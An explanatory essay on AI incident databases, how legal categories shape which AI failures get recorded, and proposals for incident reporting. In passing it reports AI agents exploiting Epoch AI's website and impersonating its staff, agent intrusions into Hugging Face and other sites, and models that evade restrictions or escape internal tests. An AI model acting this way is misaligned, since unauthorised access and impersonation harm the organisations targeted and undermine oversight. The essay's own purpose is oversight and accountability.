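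The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically takes news articles from a commercial feed and uses an AI model to label them as incidents, hazards, "complementary information" (such as updates on earlier events) or something else. The model also writes a short explanation of each label. The monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September, according to an earlier version of the OECD page. That is roughly ten times the size of the AIID, but the OECD's total includes forecasts that the AIID would exclude, such as a prediction that AI could eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years. For incidents alone, Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives a monthly figure of 435 at the start of 2026 and a recent average of more than 300.

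### How a legal event becomes an entry

A lawsuit or criminal charge gives a reporter named parties, a date and a document to quote. In the United States, a reporter who accurately summarises a court filing also has some protection against libel claims, which a reporter relying on an anonymous engineer does not have. Once the story is published, an AIID editor or the OECD's software can turn it into an entry.

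Atherton and McGregor advise AIID editors to start a new record, where possible, from a primary source such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a recall report. This makes the records more accurate, but it also favours failures already documented under some law.

For example, an AIID record from November 2026 is based on a notice to patients from Weill Cornell Medicine, a New York medical institution. Radiology researchers there had reportedly used patients' data in AI tools without authorisation. American health privacy law generally requires hospitals to tell patients about such breaches. If the researchers had used confidential engineering drawings instead, there would probably have been no notice and no AIID record.

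The law can also affect an incident's date. Editors use the date of the harm if they can establish it. Otherwise, they may use the date of a lawsuit, recall or investigation. One record concerns Eightfold, a company whose hiring tools allegedly scored job applicants in secret. The record is dated 20 January 2026, the day applicants sued, although any scoring must have happened earlier.

A second example comes from *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which lists the 148 records that the AIID added from May to July. Two of them name the Take It Down Act in their titles. One is about a man who allegedly published hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography, and it is dated 19 May 2025, the day the Act became law. This is probably because prosecutors could use the Act only against what he published from then on, though any earlier albums would have harmed the women in them just as much.

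Of the 148 new records, 19 concern errors in legal filings, policy papers, journalism and other formal documents. At least nine of these errors arose in court or tribunal cases, mostly because lawyers had filed citations or quotations that an AI system had invented. Lawyers may be unusually careless with AI. Their mistakes are also more likely to become known, because their opponents have a reason to check every citation and the judge's order is normally public. If a chatbot invents a source for a company's internal memo, the mistake could do just as much harm without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

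Official records don't automatically become database entries either. The same roundup lists one incident involving the TruDi surgical navigation system, in which a patient allegedly had a stroke, although the FDA had received at least 100 unconfirmed reports about the product.

### The Clearview complaint

Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet so that its customers can identify people. Several European regulators had fined or banned it for violating the GDPR, but it kept collecting them. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against it in Austria. The complaint was the new event, since Clearview had been collecting the photographs for years.

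The OECD's monitor classed the Clearview AI case as an AI incident. The OECD's *Clearview AI Faces Criminal Complaint in Europe for Illegal Facial Recognition Practices* explains that Clearview processes Europeans' biometric data without consent, in violation of the GDPR and privacy rights. It treats this breach of legal obligations as the harm, which the OECD's definition allows, and cites the complaint and earlier fines as signs that the harm has occurred.

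The law therefore both defines the harm and supplies the evidence for it. The fines are good evidence because regulators imposed them after investigating, but the complaint is much weaker because it is only an accusation. In a country with no data protection law, collecting the same faces could still count as a violation of human rights, but news reports would contain no fine or complaint to prompt an AI model to label it that way.

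The label is also less certain than the entry's heading suggests. The monitor classified each of the entry's 29 articles separately, 23 as incidents and six as complementary information. It labelled a Euractiv article an incident but a blog's repost of the same article complementary information. It labelled the German version of noyb's announcement an incident and the English version complementary information. The entry also includes an article about a British tribunal ruling on Clearview and another about American immigration officers' use of facial recognition.

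The complaint is arguably better labeled complementary information, because it responded to conduct that regulators had already punished. Under the AIID's rules, editors normally add a later lawsuit about a known event to the existing record as another report. A researcher counting entries could therefore find a new incident in the OECD's monitor where the AIID's editors would have added a report to an old one.

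The OECD's model used similar reasoning in another case in November 2026, when it classified the failures of the EU's new biometric border system as an incident after an EU agency sued the system's suppliers. According to the model's explanation, the legal action "further confirms the seriousness of the harm caused". Long airport queues are a real harm, but the lawsuit mainly shows that the agency thought its claim was worth bringing.

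### What studies of the databases show

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) gives the most detailed account of the problems editors face. It reviews more than 750 incidents, supported by over 3,000 reports, and identifies four kinds of ambiguity.

An AI failure can be harder to date than the legal response to it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the regulator's fine has an exact date, but nobody knows exactly when the discriminatory algorithm began to influence decisions. It is also hard to say when the harm to the families ended, since some of their children went into foster care.

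One system can also fail many people in nearly the same way. Paeth and colleagues describe how reports and investigations often group car accidents together without enough detail to separate them. For example, the AIID has a single record for an NHTSA investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Because the record is based on the investigation, those accidents count as one incident.

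Some harms are spread across so many people that no individual can show an injury. YouTube's recommendation system, for instance, allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. The AIID recorded this as an incident, although it is unclear whether any particular viewer was harmed. A court would have had trouble hearing the case because a lawsuit normally needs a claimant who has suffered a specific injury.

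Finally, some facts are unavailable or impossible to establish. The AIID relies on media reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures, which rarely describe a system's inner workings. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that to find out why an agent failed, an investigator may need its activity logs or its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons through a task. Companies seldom volunteer this information. Mandatory reporting would help, but Paeth and colleagues note that logs can be incomplete or lost, and that it may be impossible to know what would have happened without the AI.

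The review shows why legal events are easy to record in a database. A lawsuit has a filing date, named parties and a case number, even if the harm behind it has no clear beginning or end. But the review doesn't compare legal categories or estimate how many failures each one leaves out.

The study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents from AIAAIC included only incidents that were under formal investigation by the authorities or had raised significant public concern. Because an investigation was itself grounds for inclusion, the sample can't show how often failures lead to one.

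*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* attributes 58% of the incidents at least partly to organisational causes, one of which is "legal non-compliance", and only 12% to technical faults in the AI. Some of that difference may come from the law. If a company monitors its staff with AI in a country that forbids it, a regulator's fine can establish non-compliance as the cause. The same monitoring may not count as an incident in a country where it is lawful.

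The study also shows how much a database's own labels can miss. The researchers selected the 210 reports that AIAAIC had labelled as privacy or ethical issues, then checked 20 of the others at random and found that 12 also fitted their definitions. If that proportion held for all 412 unlabelled reports, the labels would have missed about 250 relevant cases, more than they found, though with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 150 to 330. The researchers kept to the labelled reports because the extra cases showed similar patterns, which is reasonable for listing types of incident but would be a poor way to count cases.

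*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to classify every incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Using the reports on each incident, the tool assigns it to a type of risk and separately rates the severity of the harm in ten categories, including physical injury, financial loss and privacy. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, so Mylius advises treating any trends as illustrative. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert reviewers to see how reliable this kind of classification is.

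The tool also sorts incidents by the EU AI Act's risk classes, from minimal to unacceptable. This is the closest any of these studies comes to recording a legal category, but the risk class describes how the Act would regulate the system, not whether anyone treated the failure as a data breach, a product defect or a crime.

None of these studies measures how a failure's legal category affects its chance of entering a database, and no other study seems to do so directly. To measure this, researchers would need a list of failures found without relying on legal or press sources, perhaps from companies' internal logs, and would then have to check which ones the databases contained. They could more easily use a tool like Mylius's to count the AIID incidents whose earliest source is a legal document or a story about one. That count would show how much the database depends on legal sources, but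 it wouldn't identify the failures missing from the database.

### How selection changes the count

Without such a study, arithmetic can at least show how large the effect might be. The number of recorded cases equals the number of actual failures multiplied by the chance that someone reports a failure and by the chance that a reported failure becomes public. The numbers in this table are invented.

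| Invented case | True failures | Chance of being reported | Chance of being published | Expected records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category with a strong reporting duty | 100 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Category with no reporting duty | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The second category after a new reporting law | 80 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 |

The first two categories have the same number of failures, but the first has 30 times as many records. In the second, each failure has a 1% chance of being recorded. If the failures are independent, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 will be recorded, in which case a reader could easily conclude that the problem didn't exist.

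In the third row, a new law makes companies five times as likely to report a failure, and reports become 2.5 times as likely to be published. The number of records rises tenfold, although failures fall by a fifth. A researcher who knew the probabilities of reporting and publication before and after the law could correct for this by dividing the tenfold rise by 12.5 (5 × 2.5), which gives 0.8, the true change in failures. Researchers can't make this correction for real AI failures because nobody knows either probability.

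American reports of child sex trafficking rose similarly after the REPORT Act made reporting mandatory. Conversely, if a change like the Digital Omnibus cut the chance of a report in the first category from 0.6 to 0.2, the expected number of records would drop from 30 to 10.

The formula is simplified, because the chances vary within a category. A death is more likely to be reported than a minor injury, and a famous company attracts more coverage than an obscure one. Each database also has its own rules for which incidents it admits. In November 2026 the OECD's monitor listed a breach at Anthropic that exposed data from more than 100 Korean corporate accounts through a flaw in another company's software. The AIID's rules would probably exclude that breach, because the AI didn't cause it.

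Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. At least 15 of the 148 records in Atherton's roundup concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election and then searched the local press for earlier cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as evidence of how often harm occurred.

The same caution applies to the AIID's rise from 233 incidents to 362. More failures, wider use of AI, greater press interest, new laws and harder-working editors could all have contributed, and the totals alone don't show how much each did. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using that share partly corrects for press interest, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the amount of news about AI is a poor measure of how much people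 use it.

### The case for collecting examples

The databases' editors can fairly reply to much of this that they collect examples and don't claim to measure rates. An engineer can learn from one well-described failure without knowing how common it is. Atherton and McGregor state that the AIID is not a comprehensive basis for calculating risk. They expect it to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news, and to under-represent harms inside private organisations. They also warn that a lack of records doesn't show that a country or industry has no incidents.

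News coverage can also bring in incidents that the law doesn't require anyone to report. The AIID has a record of a Waymo robotaxi that reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, which NHTSA's crash reporting order doesn't cover. It also records a safety test in which AI agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. The AIID learned of this because Epoch published its own account. The OECD's monitor lists a case in which Claude accidentally deleted a year's worth of a law professor's lecture notes. The professor recovered the files, and probably no law required anyone to report the deletion.

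This reply defends the databases better than it defends some of the people who use them. Help Net Security, for example, attributes the rise in reported incidents to AI's broader presence in the real world, which may be true but isn't established by the counts.

Examples can also mislead if whole types of failure are missing. An engineer who searched the AIID for past mistakes would find plenty of invented legal citations, but might find little about medical software that had slowly become less accurate. News coverage depends least on the law when people can see the failure happen, as when a car blocks an ambulance. A job applicant secretly scored by software sees only a rejection, and the public may hear about the software only if someone sues.

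## Proposals for recording failures whatever their legal category

Public databases can't list failures known only inside a company, so most proposals for better records would change what companies file and who can read it. Some would only combine reports that companies already make. Others would add failures that no law covers now, which costs more and provokes more opposition.

### One report for several authorities

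One modest proposal is the European Commission's plan, part of the Digital Omnibus, for a single entry point run by ENISA that would pass each report to every authority entitled to it. According to *Digital Omnibus package*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, companies could connect their own systems to the platform and retrieve what they had submitted, and a pilot phase would come before the launch. The platform would handle reports under six laws, including ones on critical infrastructure operators, electronic identity and digital products, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*.

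The platform would give the authorities the same account of an event instead of unconnected pieces. But a portal forwards only what a company has to report. The phone company whose faulty update had three effects would still report the misdirected bill but not the slowdown in one district or the wrong advice about emergency calls. Risk.net's *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting* reports a similar complaint from financial firms, that one portal won't necessarily simplify the underlying reporting duties.

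France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the EU-level version in their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argued that companies trust their national cybersecurity teams, which know local industries and help victims as well as collecting reports. They also argued that most companies operate in only one or a few countries and so would gain little, and that attackers who broke into a single store of reports could see the weaknesses of all 27 countries at once. The six governments preferred a public website on which ENISA would explain who must report what to whom, without storing any reports. The Commission's slides from a month earlier, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), state that the platform could technically accommodate national differences, which answers the technical doubts but not the concern about trust.

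The EU has adopted neither version. The position the Council agreed in October 2026 would create an entry point in each member state and an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The national entry points may be only loosely connected. In June, the Council presidency note *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) described a draft that would let governments configure their entry points to suit national structures and require them only to "endeavour" to make them work with one another. CENTR, the association of Europe's national domain registries, says few countries have built such entry points so far.

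It is also unclear whether AI Act reports would go through them. The Commission left these reports out. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, asked legislators in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) to add them and to use one template for all the laws. The title of the Council's draft negotiating mandate lists the AI Act among the laws to be amended, but that amendment may not concern incident reports.

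The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a shared entry point for reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and it routes each report to the right agency, as Wei and Heim explain. US cybersecurity reporting has no shared entry point, and 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate others.

### Common fields and categories

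Adding shared questions about AI to existing forms would let people search breach notices, outage reports and medical device reports for AI failures. Nobody can do this now because most of the forms don't ask about AI. Each law could keep its own rules for when a report is required and still add the same few fields. Some could come from the OECD's template, although it leaves the system's name optional. Sidhu and colleagues describe a later American proposal that would require technical data and the surrounding context as well as the type of incident, the harm and who was affected. It would use the same form for near misses.

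India has gone further by writing a technical standard, in which its Telecommunication Engineering Centre sets out the fields and categories for a database of AI incidents in telecoms and other critical digital infrastructure. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides AI governance into laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and certification. It uses incident reporting as a test case because most countries lacked nearly all of these. India now has the standard, but no law requires operators to use it.

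Agreeing on categories is harder than agreeing on fields. Some taxonomies sort incidents by cause and others by harm, and the AI Incident Database hosts several but has not applied any of them to its whole collection. Sidhu and colleagues see little wrong with having several taxonomies, since each answers a different question. They worry more about competing legal definitions, which determine who has to report. Categories also go out of date. If incidents were still sorted by a list of AI techniques written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most new ones would fall under "other". Revising the list would solve that problem but make old and new records harder to compare.

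Extra fields cost little money, but bad ones do damage, as the single "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form did.

### Adding voluntary and citizen reports

A better reporting form helps only if someone files it. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, argue that mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting each miss too much on their own. Under their proposal, a federal framework would specify the minimum information to collect, and agencies and nonprofits could adapt it to their fields. Companies would have to report certain events, and everyone else could use the voluntary and citizen channels. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents.

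These proposals are based partly on experience in American healthcare, where voluntary reporting left incidents out and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. In transport, by contrast, investigation boards establish root causes, and regulators use the findings to write safety rules.

Wei and Heim test the idea more widely by comparing nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of them have more than independent databases. The best evidence for using several channels comes from collisions between aircraft and wildlife. One study estimated that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learned of 91% of those involving commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information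 to another 7% that also came from other sources.

Mandatory reports usually make up most of the total. Device makers file an estimated 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database because the law requires it. Other channels matter because companies miss some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Outsiders also found OpenAI's agents on the German programmers' website.

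AI failures are often harder to spot than bird strikes, which leave physical evidence. A channel for citizens' reports would help when users can see that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but it would do little for job applicants who don't know that software scored them. It would also attract ordinary product complaints, which an authority would need staff to sort. California doesn't require anyone to review the public's reports, which avoids the staffing cost but probably also reduces the benefit.

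### GovAI's recommendations

In September 2026 GovAI, an AI policy research centre, published a brief by Zaheed Kara that responds directly to that year's agent incidents. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
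4. Require more reliable attribution of agents.
5. Specify which data developers of the most advanced models must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would capture the most new events. They would end the argument over whether EU law covers a model that its developer is still testing, and under them California could have received a report on the Hugging Face intrusion even though nobody was hurt. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) does not go as far. It would treat the development of advanced AI as "security-critical", like civilian nuclear power and aviation, but its mandatory regime starts only after deployment, so it apparently would not cover an escape from an internal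 test of an unreleased model.

Collecting near misses takes a lot of work because there are so many. Wei and Heim cite one estimate that they happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. At that ratio, a developer with ten harmful events a year would have 3,000 near misses, and someone would have to decide which of a model's failed attempts could have caused harm.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report events likely to change what the government or the public understands about risk, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in hacking or biology, or failures of safeguards. An agency could revise the list of reportable events and drop types once people understood them well. This would produce fewer and better reports, but a company could too easily decide that an event had taught it nothing new. A short list of examples would help, beginning with any unauthorised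 access to another organisation's systems.

Wider reporting duties could also discourage testing. If a company must report only what its risk assessments turn up, it has a reason to do fewer assessments or do them badly. To prevent this, Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the assessments. They also favour periodic reports, partly because a deadline tied to a product launch encourages companies to rush.

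Independent investigations would record the company's own conduct, which the voluntary investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion left out. GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. An investigator with legal powers could ask for more information, but would need scarce technical staff and access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets. One model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which has no regulatory power and lets outside experts and interested parties take part in its investigations. According to Wei and Heim, companies are more willing to cooperate because they gain access to information about the accident.

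Better attribution would help victims who can see an intruder in their logs but can't tell whose it is, or who, like the Philadelphia police, don't know that an AI was involved. It could also expose what ordinary users do with their agents, so a rule would have to limit who could look up an agent's owner and when.

Preserving data poses a similar risk to privacy, because logs contain users' conversations. Sidhu and colleagues warn that even pseudonyms and aggregation may not protect people fully. They would still keep both technical records of what users asked and what the agent did, and organisational records of design changes, safeguards and approvals. If a log shows that an agent used a password, for example, a record of approvals may be the only evidence of whether an engineer had allowed it.

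Developers already have a private channel for sharing some lessons. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but says the details of how they use it are unclear. GovAI's seventh recommendation would make sharing mandatory and have someone check that the repairs were made, which a voluntary agreement between competitors is unlikely to do.

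### When protection brings in more reports

Proponents of safe harbours usually cite aviation. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System shields most reports from enforcement and removes the names from them, and it has produced information that the FAA couldn't get elsewhere. Surveys also support safe harbours. In one cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, though stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual behaviour.

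Hardly any companies joined the railways' copy of the scheme, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. A neutral recipient and a promise of confidentiality evidently aren't enough. The FAA, by contrast, had involved the industry in designing its scheme from the start, and pilots could see the safety warnings it produced. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would behave like airlines. AI companies compete fiercely and guard technical details, and their staff have almost no unions, whereas unions help to run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes.

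Anonymity suits individuals better than companies. Fear of reprisals is a main reason employees don't report, and some remain afraid even when nobody can identify them. But investigators can't question an anonymous source, and anonymous reports may be less reliable. Most mandatory schemes for companies therefore let the authority know who filed the report, even if the public doesn't. For AI, it probably makes sense to let an engineer report anonymously but require the developer to give its name.

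Sending reports to a body without regulatory powers also loses the deterrent effect of reporting. After American states required companies to report cybersecurity incidents to their attorneys general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. A confidential learning scheme would probably not have that effect. But some regulators avoid asking for reports that might make them look bad, and companies can be evasive. When NHTSA investigated suspected vehicle defects under unclear disclosure rules, manufacturers denied that the defects existed, and one later recalled vehicles for faults it had said were not safety problems.

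Since a single scheme rarely achieves both learning and accountability, Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate ones. A confidential channel could collect reports of near misses, which most experts think should go unpunished because nobody was harmed, while a regulator could receive mandatory reports of serious harm. The comparison is a good guide to these trade-offs, but it covers only the United States and doesn't calculate whether AI incident reporting would be worth its cost.

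The hardest choice is what a safe harbour should protect. If it shielded a company from liability for the event itself, a family might lose its lawsuit because the company had reported the event. A narrower version would stop plaintiffs and regulators from using the report as evidence but leave chat logs and internal documents available. That would partly address the fear that reporting invites lawsuits, though a candid report could still help a lawyer find other evidence. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot makes sense, since nobody knows how AI companies would respond.

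Financial incentives could supplement legal protection. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that developers joining a voluntary scheme pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. A developer that joined but did not report failures would lose money.

### Objections and replies

Authorities could receive more trivial reports than they can handle. Other industries deal with this by filtering reports in stages. American pesticide reporting works at five levels, with local bodies passing cases to higher ones. The international scheme for nuclear incidents generally expects a country to have a national system before it joins. An AI regulator could similarly take immediate reports of severe events and a quarterly summary of minor ones. Arnold and Llerena would also accept a brief notice at first and a full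 account once the company had dealt with the event. However, a clerk who discards a report that seems trivial may miss the first sign of a new kind of failure.

Reports may also reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to break into a system. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, calls for timely information to reach "the right sets of actors", which need not include the public. Limiting who receives the information is plainly right for an unpatched security flaw. The case for it is weaker when a model tends to evade restrictions, because no single patch removes that tendency and other developers need to know about it. An authority could publish the lesson promptly and hold back the technical details until the victim had repaired its systems. Companies could also be allowed to combine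 and anonymise their reports, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, but so few companies develop the most advanced models that a report vague enough to hide the company might also hide the lesson.

Companies reasonably complain about having to report one event several times. Lawmakers can fix this by letting one report satisfy several laws or by exempting companies from some of the reporting requirements, and the choice affects what gets recorded. Under the AI Act's exceptions for medical devices, manufacturers report most deaths to one authority and discrimination to another. Sending the same report to both would save manufacturers nearly as much work as the exceptions do, and would keep the evidence together.

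The last objection is that a central AI body would know less than the regulators it bypassed. An aviation or medical regulator can tell when a report makes no technical sense, and companies are used to dealing with it. But the specialist regulator could keep the case while the central body received a copy of the report, much as the National Response Center passes reports of rail accidents to the railway regulator. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience argues that Britain's government should learn of new kinds of AI harm through such a process rather than from the news. Many failures of general-purpose chatbots fall under no single regulator, so in those cases there is no established expertise to lose.
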